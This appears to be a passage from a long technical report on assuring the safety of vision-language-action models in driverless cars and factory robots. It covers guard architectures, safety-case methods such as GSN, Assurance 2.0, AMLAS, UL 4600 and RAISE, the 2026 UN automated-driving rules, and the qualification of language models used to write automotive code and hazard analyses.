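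In a conventional cell, the last step, cutting the power, would be the easiest to certify. A Siemens reference design for an emergency stop does this with two contactors, which are heavy switches. The complete chain has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years, and the contactors account for a fifth of that rate. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. The robot must therefore keep its balance software running to remain safe, and nobody has a failure rate for that software. Ding and colleagues, who call this the "fail-passive gap", claim no certification for the complete system.

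The robot's stopping time depends on where it is in its step. It can halt quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot down in the right place, because an abrupt stop could make it fall. The researchers measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the halt alone. They estimated a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole chain, but this includes only 39 milliseconds for the radio link, which can take up to 192 milliseconds before a timer forces a stop. With the longer delay, the total is 1.27 seconds.

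At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 2 metres in that time, including 1.6 metres during the balanced halt. The light curtain would have to be at least 2 metres from the robot, but the cell's shorter side is only 1.5 metres. If the robot is walking towards the curtain, the required distance is greater.

In 12 trials, the researchers interrupted the radio link in four ways, and the robot came to a stable standstill each time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. At 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 trials are still consistent with a fall rate of up to 22%. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to stop category 1 in the machinery standards, in which the machine stops under control and then loses power. Category 2, a controlled stop with the power left on, seems closer because the robot keeps its power to stay standing.

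Existing standards do not cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that need active control to stay upright, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft that national experts were reviewing in June 2026. It covers robots on legs or balancing wheels in workplaces closed to the public, but excludes remote-controlled robots and, like ISO 10218-2, the handling of dangerous loads. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites. For now, a safety case is much easier to make for a robot on a stable wheeled base than for a humanoid, because the base stays upright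 without power.

### Guards in cars and robots in 2025 and 2026

Developers say they have adopted the pattern. In a December 2025 blog post, Waymo said its cars have a validation layer that checks the paths its learned model generates. The company says the model also produces a structured description of objects and roads, which makes such checks possible. If the validation layer relies only on that description, it would share the model's perception errors, as in row 3 of the table, but if it also uses lidar or radar directly, it could come closer to a backup guard.

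Halos is NVIDIA's safety programme, which includes chips, software and development tools. In January 2026 NVIDIA presented the driving software of the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two parallel systems under Halos, a learned one that normally drives and a conventional one that provides safety limits. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a component decides whether the learned system can handle a situation and, if not, hands over to the conventional one. This resembles the Simplex pattern, but Sha's switching rule is based on calculating whether the car can still be rescued. A rule based on confidence depends on judging whether the model is right, and learned models are often confident when they are wrong. The driver of the CLA must also supervise the system, so experience with it will not show how the switch performs in a car without a driver.

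NVIDIA has extended Halos to robots. It promotes watching a robot with cameras mounted in the building, which can see a worker behind a shelf before the robot can. This helps most where the robot's own scanner has a blind corner, but if the cameras use a neural network to recognise people, the safety function depends on learned perception again.

All of this information comes from the companies. An assessor would need to know how often each guard intervenes, how many of those interventions are false, and how many dangerous paths it misses.

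### AI classes in TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 combines usage levels A1 to D, which describe where the AI is used, with three classes that describe how well engineers can assure the technology.

| Class | Can engineers assure the AI? | Requirements at usage levels A1 to C |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | The existing standards |
| II | Yes, with existing standards and additional methods | A set of requirements chosen for the usage level |
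| III | No, because no sufficient methods are known | None known |

At level D, where strict separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function, existing standards are enough for all three classes. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning during operation.

One system can contain components of different classes. ISO/IEC places the ordinary program libraries that run a neural network in Class I, but expects the trained model to be in Class II or III. A vision-language-action (VLA) model with billions of parameters is probably in Class III today, because no known method verifies its behaviour well enough.

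The robot's VLA is at level C because it affects how often the scanner has to stop the robot, and the table offers no way to approve Class III at level C. Read literally, the table rules out a VLA even if the scanner works perfectly. The developer could argue for level D by designing the protective stop for the worst case, in which the robot drives at people at full speed all day. The VLA could then not make the stop less effective than its designers assumed. This seems reasonable, and the table is only an example in a non-binding report, but an assessor could reject the argument.

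Such an argument is harder to make for the car. As long as no guard can prevent every serious accident on its own, the car's VLA remains at level A1, where Class III has no route to approval either.

The successor, the TS 22440 series, could settle some of this. Experts on AI and functional safety are writing it in a joint working group, according to the British standards body BSI. The series also considers how security threats can affect safety. The first part contains the requirements. Engineers should use it together with existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's notice, so it will not replace IEC 61508. Developers who need a certificate before the series is finished have to agree with their assessor on how much of the safety argument can rely on a guard.

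## The safety case

The maker of the imagined car now has a hazard analysis, test results and a guard that overrides dangerous paths from the VLA. In a safety case, the carmaker argues in writing that these make the car safe enough, so that an assessor can check the reasoning for mistakes instead of having to work it out from the evidence.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases spread through British industry after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms submit a safety case to the regulator.

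A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car stops within 21 metres". Evidence is what the maker can show to support the claim, such as brake test records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why tests with new tyres also count for worn ones. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes using safety cases to approve automated vehicles. The evidence would cover the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the maker's safety management.

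A prescriptive standard works more like a checklist. ISO 26262 lists methods for each ASIL, and the assessor checks that the carmaker used them. Salay and Czarnecki's count suggests that many of those methods do not work on a VLA, so the maker of the imagined car could not complete the list. With a safety case, the maker can offer other evidence if it explains why that evidence is good enough. HORIBA MIRA recommends safety cases partly for this flexibility.

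The flexibility of a safety case makes it harder to assess. An assessor can check whether engineers reviewed the code, but two competent assessors can disagree about whether simulated fog is enough like real fog. In practice, carmakers both follow standards and write safety cases. ISO 26262 itself requires a safety case, and a carmaker can cite compliance with a standard as evidence in one.

### A fragment for the driverless car

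Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. A widely used notation for this is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims appear as goals, in rectangles. A strategy, in a parallelogram, explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Solutions, in circles, are the evidence, and contexts, in rounded boxes, state the conditions under which a goal applies. Written as a list, a small part of the car's safety case might look like this:

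- Goal G1: The car's risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low.
  - Context C1: The car drives only in the districts of its ODD, at up to 50 km/h and not in snow.
  - Strategy S1: Argue that the guard stops the car in time, whatever path the VLA proposes.
    - Goal G2: The guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who are in the car's path 21 metres ahead.
      - Solution Sn1: 3,000 track tests with dummies, without a miss.
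    - Goal G3: The car comes to a standstill within 21 metres of the point where the guard detects a pedestrian.
      - Solution Sn2: Records of brake tests from 50 km/h.

The test results are invented. The 21 metres is the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h, as in the earlier braking example. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a miss let the carmaker claim with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. None of the goals depends on how well the VLA drives.

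A reader can follow this reasoning in a minute, but it can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that GSN offers little guidance on judging whether the evidence is sufficient. They add that engineers sometimes draw a GSN tree to document decisions they have already made.

### Attacking the fragment

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Its main addition is the defeater, a reason to think a claim is false or an argument does not work. The people who write the case must search for defeaters and either resolve each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

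Rain is one defeater for the fragment. The ODD excludes snow but not wet roads, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s². It would then need about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so G3 would be false on a wet road even if the dry-road tests were sound. The carmaker could limit the car to 40 km/h in the wet, which would bring the stopping distance back to 21 metres. The fragment would then need a new goal, that the car detects when the road is wet, and evidence for it.

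Another defeater concerns the dummies. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step in an argument, as Chen and colleagues describe them, which makes it easier to find where the fragment changes the subject:

| Step | What it does | In the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes an abstract claim specific | From "the car is safe" to a low risk of hitting a pedestrian |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | From detecting people to detecting dummies |
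| Decomposition | Splits a claim into smaller ones | From G1 to G2 and G3 |
| Calculation | Supports a claim with numbers | From 3,000 tests to one miss in 1,000 |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to data | From G2 to the record of the track tests |

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) tree does not show that the tests used dummies in place of people. If every dummy was an upright adult, the 3,000 tests provide little evidence about a person who has fallen in the road, even though the calculation is correct and the tests may all be valid.

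A worse problem with the decomposition is that G2 and G3 cover only pedestrians whom the guard can see from 21 metres away. Assurance 2.0 requires a side claim to justify each step, which here would be that a car that satisfies G2 and G3 has an acceptably low risk of hitting pedestrians. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. The car travels almost seven metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 44 km/h, even though it satisfies both G2 and G3.

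To stop within ten metres, the car would already have to be driving at no more than about 32 km/h. For a child who appears five metres ahead, the limit is about 20 km/h. The carmaker could program such limits for every street with parked vehicles. The safety argument would then not depend on the VLA, but the taxi would be slow. A good driver slows down selectively, after noticing a ball or a pair of feet under the van. If the carmaker wants to rely on the VLA for that, it has to add a goal about the VLA's behaviour to the safety case and support it. The factory's task is easier because it knows where its blind corners are and can make the robot slow down at each of them.

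Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters to continue until no credible new information would overturn the conclusion, a standard they call indefeasible confidence. This seems attainable for goal G3, which depends on brakes, tyres and road surfaces. But nobody knows how to tell when the search is complete for a goal about how a VLA reacts to everything that can happen beside a parked van.

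### Arguing for a learned component with AMLAS

The best-known method for supporting a goal about a learned component is AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Researchers at York published it in 2021. It has six stages, and each one produces both evidence and a piece of GSN argument:

1. Engineers describe the component, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the whole system places on it.
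2. They turn these into requirements for the model, such as how precisely it must locate a pedestrian and in what light.
3. They specify what data the model needs, collect it, and justify that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and explain their choices.
5. They verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. They install the model in the system and test the two together.

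This approach suits a component with a single task. Yu and colleagues list several driving systems for which researchers have written safety cases using AMLAS or related methods. One is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. Its developers knew what it had to recognise, so they could collect images to match.

A VLA is hard to fit into the first two stages because it has no single job. Engineers can give a pedestrian detector its share of the car's safety requirements, but a VLA that handles the whole trip must meet all of them. The factory robot's requirements are not fixed, since a worker can ask it to do something nobody has asked for before. A developer can also change what a VLA does by rewriting the standing instructions in its prompt, without changing any parameters. The requirements and the evidence therefore have to apply to the model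 together with its prompt.

The third stage assumes that the engineers control the data. This assumption fails when another company has already trained the model, because the carmaker cannot show that the supplier's data was balanced. The same problem arises under ISO/PAS 8800.

The carmaker's inability to see the training data also undermines the fifth stage, verification. Suppose the carmaker verifies the model on a public collection of driving videos. The model may do well because the supplier trained it on the same videos, and the carmaker has no way to check this.

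Carmakers can solve that last problem by filming new scenes with their own cars after the supplier has finished training. They can then treat the purchased model as a black box and support their goal mainly with test results from the fifth and sixth stages. This is a reasonable way to use AMLAS, but it gives up the evidence from the data and relies almost entirely on testing, which would take hundreds of millions of miles for rare and deadly events.

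Chen and colleagues also say that the evidence is laborious to produce and that few software tools support the work. They add that AMLAS concentrates on the time before release and does not fully deal with a model that continues to learn in service.

### UL 4600

AMLAS covers a component, while UL 4600 covers the whole product, including the maintenance of the car and the people around it. The American safety organisation UL first published the standard in 2020, and it applies to vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision.

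UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not dictate a notation, a technology or a minimum number of test miles. Most of the document consists of long lists of topics, and the maker has to address each required topic in its safety case or justify leaving it out. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For the fragment above, a suitable indicator would be the share of pedestrians whom the guard detects later than it should.

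The lists are most useful for preventing omissions. A carmaker is more likely to consider a child hidden behind a van if the standard requires it to write about hidden road users. The lists do less to improve the quality of the answers, and they cannot anticipate every instruction that people will give to a machine that understands ordinary language.

The carmaker depends on suppliers to disclose information about the parts it buys. A supplier of brake controllers expects to provide failure rates and test reports because its customers have asked for them for decades. A company that sells a general-purpose language model usually has not built it for cars and may regard its training data as a trade secret. UL 4600 allows the carmaker to use tests or a guard to compensate for the missing information, but the missing information remains a defeater that an assessor should expect to see in the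 safety case.

### RAISE, a method for cars that take instructions

Yu and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a method for VLAs that focuses on what passengers say to the car. It starts with the extended hazard analysis described earlier, which covers both dangerous and harmless instructions.

The results feed into two argument patterns, which are GSN trees with blanks to fill in. The Reject Instruction pattern supports the claim that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern supports the claim that it follows safe ones. Both patterns divide their claim by driving situation. For the imagined car, one completed goal might be "At an intersection, the car refuses to turn left in front of oncoming traffic".

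The two patterns are useful only together, because a car could satisfy the first by refusing every instruction and the second by obeying every instruction.

To build the safety case, engineers write the top goal, fill in the patterns and break goals down further where necessary. They then search the system's documents for suitable evidence for each goal at the bottom of the tree. If the patterns have weaknesses, which Yu and colleagues call "cold spots", engineers are meant to repair them.

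The researchers tried this on SimLingo, the simulated driving VLA. Their top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. This goal applies only when the car drives in the CARLA simulator, its only sensor is a camera, and other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Below the top goal, separate branches cover rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones in each situation.

The case study shows that the patterns can be filled in for one system, SimLingo. It does not show that SimLingo is safe, because the paper does not measure how often SimLingo obeys a dangerous instruction or refuses a safe one. To claim a failure rate below 1% in each of the nine driving situations, the researchers would need to test about 300 dangerous instructions per situation, or 2,700 in all, and as many safe ones, with no wrong responses.

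Applying the patterns to SimLingo also makes the trial easy, because Yu and colleagues derived them from their hazard analysis of that system and from scenarios for a similar one, LMDrive. A better test would have other engineers apply the patterns to a system that was not used to develop them. The contexts further limit the conclusion, because real pedestrians do not behave randomly. They look at cars, follow each other across the road and run for buses.

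Engineers using RAISE look for evidence that supports each goal, but the method has no separate step for finding evidence against it. Yu and colleagues do expect the finished tree to reveal missing safety requirements, and they plan to cover ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions in later work. For now, RAISE is a sensible outline for the part of a safety case that deals with instructions. One simulated system is not enough to support the paper's suggestion that RAISE can already give clear guidance to engineers at Toyota, Tesla and Waymo.

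### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are about to become a legal requirement for driverless cars in many countries. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted international rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, like the United States, let makers certify their own.

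| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Authorities approve vehicle types under common rules | Each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of it |
| Status | Draft until the period for objections ends | Established in June 2026 |

The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The number 185 comes from the final amendments, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The number is still in square brackets in the official notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July.

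That notice also gives governments six months to object to the regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so. Otherwise it enters into force on adoption, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that this was expected in about a month. A country can also declare that it will not apply the regulation.

The global version has no direct effect in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public in January whether the draft conflicts with American standards. It explains that a country may decide it cannot adopt the rules and give its reasons in writing. China told the working group that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

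Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark. In Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm likewise contrasts the safety case with a single bright-line measure of performance. The main requirements are:

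- The maker runs a safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and auditors check it. Such a system would, for instance, determine who may approve a new version of the VLA and on what grounds.
- The maker submits a safety case to show that the system can perform the entire driving task safely.
- The maker tests in simulation, on a track and on the road, and shows that its test environments are credible. A carmaker that uses a generated street as evidence would have to show that the car reacts to it as it would to a real one.
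- The maker monitors its vehicles after the sale and reports on their safety. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety-relevant data.

European carmakers already know much of this from the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, which provide for a safety management system, criteria for judging virtual tests, and reports from vehicles in use.

The January draft required the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, but it has no numerical threshold.

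A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets the maker either compare the car with a reference driver or examine the car's behaviour directly, and favours neither approach. In the case of the child behind the van, one carmaker could calculate whether an alert driver would have stopped in time. Another could argue that a careful driver would have slowed down beforehand and show that its car does so too. The first car could pass by braking quickly from 50 km/h, even though the second would be much less likely to hit the child. An authority will have to compare such arguments without a common scale.

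Other terms in the rules are still under discussion. In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) stresses that the rules do not depend on the technology inside the car. The maker of a VLA can therefore seek approval using tests, guards and field data instead of a complete specification of the software. The maker and the authority are left to decide how much evidence a model with unknown training data needs. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated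 Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

### Can a safety case be written to persuade?

The company that wants to sell the car also writes the car's safety case. It chooses the claims, the contexts and the evidence, and it knows the car far better than the assessor does. A narrow context can make a weak claim true. For example, the top goal for SimLingo applies only in a simulator. Language models that draft safety cases may also make it easier to produce a polished argument.

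The people preparing a safety case can also deceive themselves. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. In his official 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption.

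Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that it is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion.

Assurance 2.0 builds that advice into the safety case by requiring the team that writes it to search for defeaters. This helps if the team searches seriously, but a team that writes both the argument and the objections to it may pick objections it can already answer. Chen and colleagues still count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's unsolved problems. They propose a systematic list of questions about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment, to be asked in each phase of the car's life (requirements, verification and the time after release). Like the lists in UL 4600, these questions can help a team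 find topics it forgot, but they can't reveal whether its answers are honest.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that companies can also satisfy a checklist without thinking. That is fair, and no adequate checklist exists for a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so returning to prescriptive rules would in practice mean refusing approval. Some people would accept that outcome, but those who wouldn't need ways to make misleading safety cases easier to expose.

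Safety claims are much more useful when they are specific enough to be proved false. An assessor can hardly test the claim that "the guard detects pedestrians reliably", because the carmaker can explain away almost any accident as an exception. A testable claim would be that "the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who are in the car's path 21 metres ahead". If the guard misses five of the first 1,000 such pedestrians on the road, that claim is almost certainly wrong, because a guard that missed exactly one in 1,000 would miss five or more only about 0.4% of the time. The reporting duty in the UN rules could give authorities the data for such checks, as long as the cars record the misses that did not end in a crash.

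## Human responsibility when AI helps to build the system

Engineers write the claims in a safety case and the requirements, code and tests that support them. Many now use language models for parts of this work. If a model drafts the code for an emergency brake and an engineer approves it after two minutes, the documents list the engineer as responsible for the code, but the engineer may not know what it does.

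### What the standards require of people

ISO 26262 requires a carmaker to appoint a project manager and a safety manager for each development project. Every document the standard calls for, such as a hazard analysis or a test report, must name its author and the person who approved it. Other people then review the most important documents.

Engineers must also be able to trace code to requirements. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car supplier AUMOVIO. In one example, a function checks that an engine's speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute, and a comment in the code cites the number of the requirement that sets this range. A separate database holds the requirement's full text, so a reviewer can look it up by number and compare it with the code.

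The human responsibility principle of Bucaioni and colleagues covers every engineering decision, whereas the standards attach names only to documents and pieces of code. When a compiler translates a brake controller's source code into machine instructions, it makes thousands of decisions about where to store values, and no engineer approves each one. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), engineers can either check a tool's output by hand or use a qualified tool. The company that uses the tool is fully responsible for its qualification, even if the vendor supplies most of the documents.

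Read literally, the principle would therefore rule out compilers. It becomes workable if it also allows a decision to be traced to the person responsible for the tool that made it. ISO 26262 specifies what that person must show.

### Tool confidence levels

Part 8 of ISO 26262 asks two questions about every software tool, which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* summarises:

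- Tool impact (TI): Could a malfunction of the tool put an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one? If engineers can argue that it could not, the tool gets TI1. Otherwise it gets TI2.
- Tool error detection (TD): How confident are the engineers that they would prevent or detect wrong output? High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything else gives TD3.

The two answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as itemis' *Tool qualification* shows:

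| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) needs no qualification. The name confuses even specialists. Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, labels TCL1 "low confidence", while Siemens calls it a high level of confidence. Both descriptions make sense, because engineers who trust the checks around a tool need little confidence in the tool itself.

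The tool impact (TI) level applies to one use of a tool in one project. The same language model has TI1 when it suggests names for test folders and TI2 when it drafts brake code.

At TCL2 and TCL3, engineers must qualify the tool by one or more of four methods. The testing company TÜV SÜD lists how strongly the standard recommends each method at TCL3, where ++ means "highly recommended" and + means "recommended":

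| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a record of successful use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluate how the vendor developed the tool | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validate the tool with tests | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Develop the tool to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

All four are difficult for a general-purpose language model. Its current version has usually been on the market for only months, and its vendor discloses little about the training. Vendors did not develop these models to a safety standard. Validation is also difficult because nobody can list everything that engineers might type into a model.

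### A language model that writes brake-control code

Suppose a language model writes the code that applies the imagined car's brakes, which must reach full force within 0.5 seconds of the guard's signal. The model adds a step that waits until the signal has been steady for 0.2 seconds. The brakes now need 0.7 seconds, although the added step looks like sensible protection against electrical noise.

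The model could clearly introduce a dangerous error, so it has TI2. The TD class depends on what happens to the code next:

| What happens to the code | Error detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who prompted the model reads the code and approves it | TD3 | TCL3 |
| The same model also writes the tests | TD2 at best | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Other people write tests from the requirements and run them on the real brake controller, and a static analyser checks the code | TD1, if the stage is thorough | TCL1 |

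In the first case, the engineer may well accept the delay, and the carmaker would have to qualify the model at the strictest level. In the second, the model may misread the requirement the same way in both the code and the test. For example, it could treat half a second as the time until the brakes begin to act, and then write a test that its own code passes.

In the third case, a test engineer measures 0.7 seconds and rejects the code. If the carmaker can justify high confidence in this testing stage, the model needs no qualification, even though it writes code for an ASIL D function. This resembles the Simplex pattern, because the safety argument depends on a check outside the model.

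One good test is not enough for TD1. If the code counts milliseconds in a 16-bit variable, the count returns to zero after 65.5 seconds, so a ten-second brake test would not reveal the fault. The third case therefore includes a static analyser, a program that searches code for errors without running it. The engineers also have to measure which parts of the code their tests never execute. The grades in the table are judgements, and an assessor could give a weaker test stage TD2.

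### When the vendor changes the model

According to Bagnara, before engineers can classify a tool, they must record which tool they use, its configuration, its purpose, the computer environment and the highest ASIL. If the tool is a model that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change its parameters or hidden instructions, or withdraw it, and any earlier test results then apply to a tool the engineers no longer have.

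In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed programmers at a business-software company as they adopted AI tools. Three major new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, but the company's logs did not record which model a programmer was using. A carmaker with such logs could not tell from them which model had helped write its software.

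The carmaker can avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers and keeping the version, settings and prompt fixed. This makes the tool identifiable, but the requirements it takes as input are still free text, and a small change in their wording can produce different code.

Checkers are easier to qualify because their tasks are narrower. For example, an analyser might look for code that uses a memory address without first checking that the address is valid. To test it, engineers can write a few hundred small programs, put the error into half of them, and count how many errors the analyser misses. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying an existing verification tool in a similar way, using a test set without examining the tool's internal workings.

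These results remain valid when the vendor updates the language model, because the analyser has not changed. However, a new model may make different mistakes, and the analyser finds only the kinds it was built to find. Engineers should therefore check after an update whether more errors reach the later test stages.

### Language models in hazard analysis

No such test stage exists for a hazard analysis, so engineers depend on people to find its errors. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) examined the quality of AI-drafted analyses in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*. They built a series of prompts for GPT-4 that turned a description of a car function into hazardous events, risk grades and safety goals. Ordinary code passed results from one step to the next, and the whole analysis took less than a day.

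The researchers chose a function that steers around obstacles because little information about it was public. In an early trial without instructions, the model had done well on automatic emergency braking, which is widely documented, but poorly on the steering function. Tests on familiar functions can therefore make a model look more capable than it is.

Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing that a model had written them, and made 71 comments. In one event, the scenario described a truck approaching from the left, but the explanation of the severity grade referred to "a large stationary object". Other comments concerned vague or overlapping safety goals. The experts disagreed about whether the model had found all the relevant events. They gave high marks for providing a safety goal for every event with possible injuries, but a conventional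 script had ensured that.

Nouri and colleagues then improved the prompts and let four members of a company's safety team try the tool on a new function. The team found most safety goals well structured, although some were irrelevant or didn't fully cover the hazard. One member preferred too many suggestions to too few, because people can discard the bad ones. The evidence consists of opinions, and Nouri and colleagues don't report how many hazards the model missed. The first group also reviewed under unusually good conditions, because they didn't know that the text came from a model, so this couldn't make them trust it more or less.

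Later work has been more ambitious, but the evidence is mixed. In *Mind the Economic Safety Gap*, Kreutz, Drabek and Beck present a hazard analysis assistant from the Fraunhofer research organisation. They expect it could cut safety assurance from months to weeks, but were still evaluating this with companies, and they want a safety engineer to verify every result. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) instructs the model to give a confidence level for each hazard, to flag every standard it cites for checking, and never to present its analysis as ready for certification. Such instructions help only when the model follows them, and the safety team in the earlier study saw that it sometimes did not.

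For the factory robot, the difficulty begins with the model's input. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that existing tools work from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but a robot that understands language acts on open-ended instructions. A hazard like the bottle of acid comes from the instruction and the object, so an assistant given only the list can easily miss it.

### A test with 3,000 industrial cases

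Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, measured accuracy on a larger scale. They collected 3,000 hazard analysis cases from industrial projects, all about unintended acceleration in cars, and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. The models had to describe each hazardous event and rate its severity, exposure and controllability.

The researchers scored the resulting ASILs with a measure called macro-F1. For each level, precision P is the share of the model's assignments to that level that are right, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. These combine into

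F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over all levels, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. A perfect model scores 1. The best result was 0.261, from GPT-5.5 with three solved examples in its prompt. When the researchers also asked it to write out its reasoning first, its score fell to 0.122.

The direction of the errors matters more than the score. Across all nine models, 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C came out as QM, the grade below ASIL A. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the share rose to 41.0%. Rating a hazard too high mainly costs money. In one such case, a person was crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down from 40 km/h. The engineers considered this easy to control (C1), which gave ASIL B, but the model rated it C3, which gave ASIL D.

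Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program with fixed rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. They had tested each model with two kinds of prompt, giving 18 combinations of model and prompt. The program beat five of them on ASIL and 13 on controllability.

The paper concludes that models write plausible hazard descriptions but grade risk badly. The first part of this conclusion overstates the quality of the descriptions. The models listed the people at risk almost perfectly, but on a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. These low scores may be partly unfair, because in one example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the scenario as printed.

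The cases cover a single malfunction. Even the two engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed on only about 90% of them, and reviewing an answer is easier than producing one. These results support using a model to suggest hazards that a workshop might overlook and having engineers assign the grades.

### Generating embedded code

Researchers have tried several ways to generate code for cars. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) lists studies that start from plain text or formal specifications. One study turns written requirements into a model in Simulink, a design program for control systems, and then into C code. In *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), a language model writes C++ code for adaptive cruise control and revises it using the errors found by tests and static analysis. The researchers then ran the result in the CARLA simulator.

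Carmakers usually also require code to follow MISRA, a set of rules against error-prone ways of writing C and C++. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which four popular chatbots and coding tools produced no MISRA-compliant C++ code by default. For their own experiment, they took more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and set 822 aside for testing. They gave models the requirements and interface of each function, had them generate the rest, and counted violations of rules inspired by industry standards.

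An unmodified open model, Qwen3-32B, broke 1.22 coding rules per C function when the prompt contained the rules. A version trained further on a cleaned set of AUMOVIO's code broke 1.67. On C++, the trained version broke the fewest, at 1.25. The generated C code had fewer violations than the code AUMOVIO's engineers had shipped, but Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the kind of code that scores well on their checkers, not to better code. The checkers search for text patterns and cannot follow how data moves through a program.

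The experiment also did not test whether the functions met their requirements. A function that wrongly rejects an engine speed of exactly 6,000 could still comply with every rule, so fewer violations do not justify a higher TD class.

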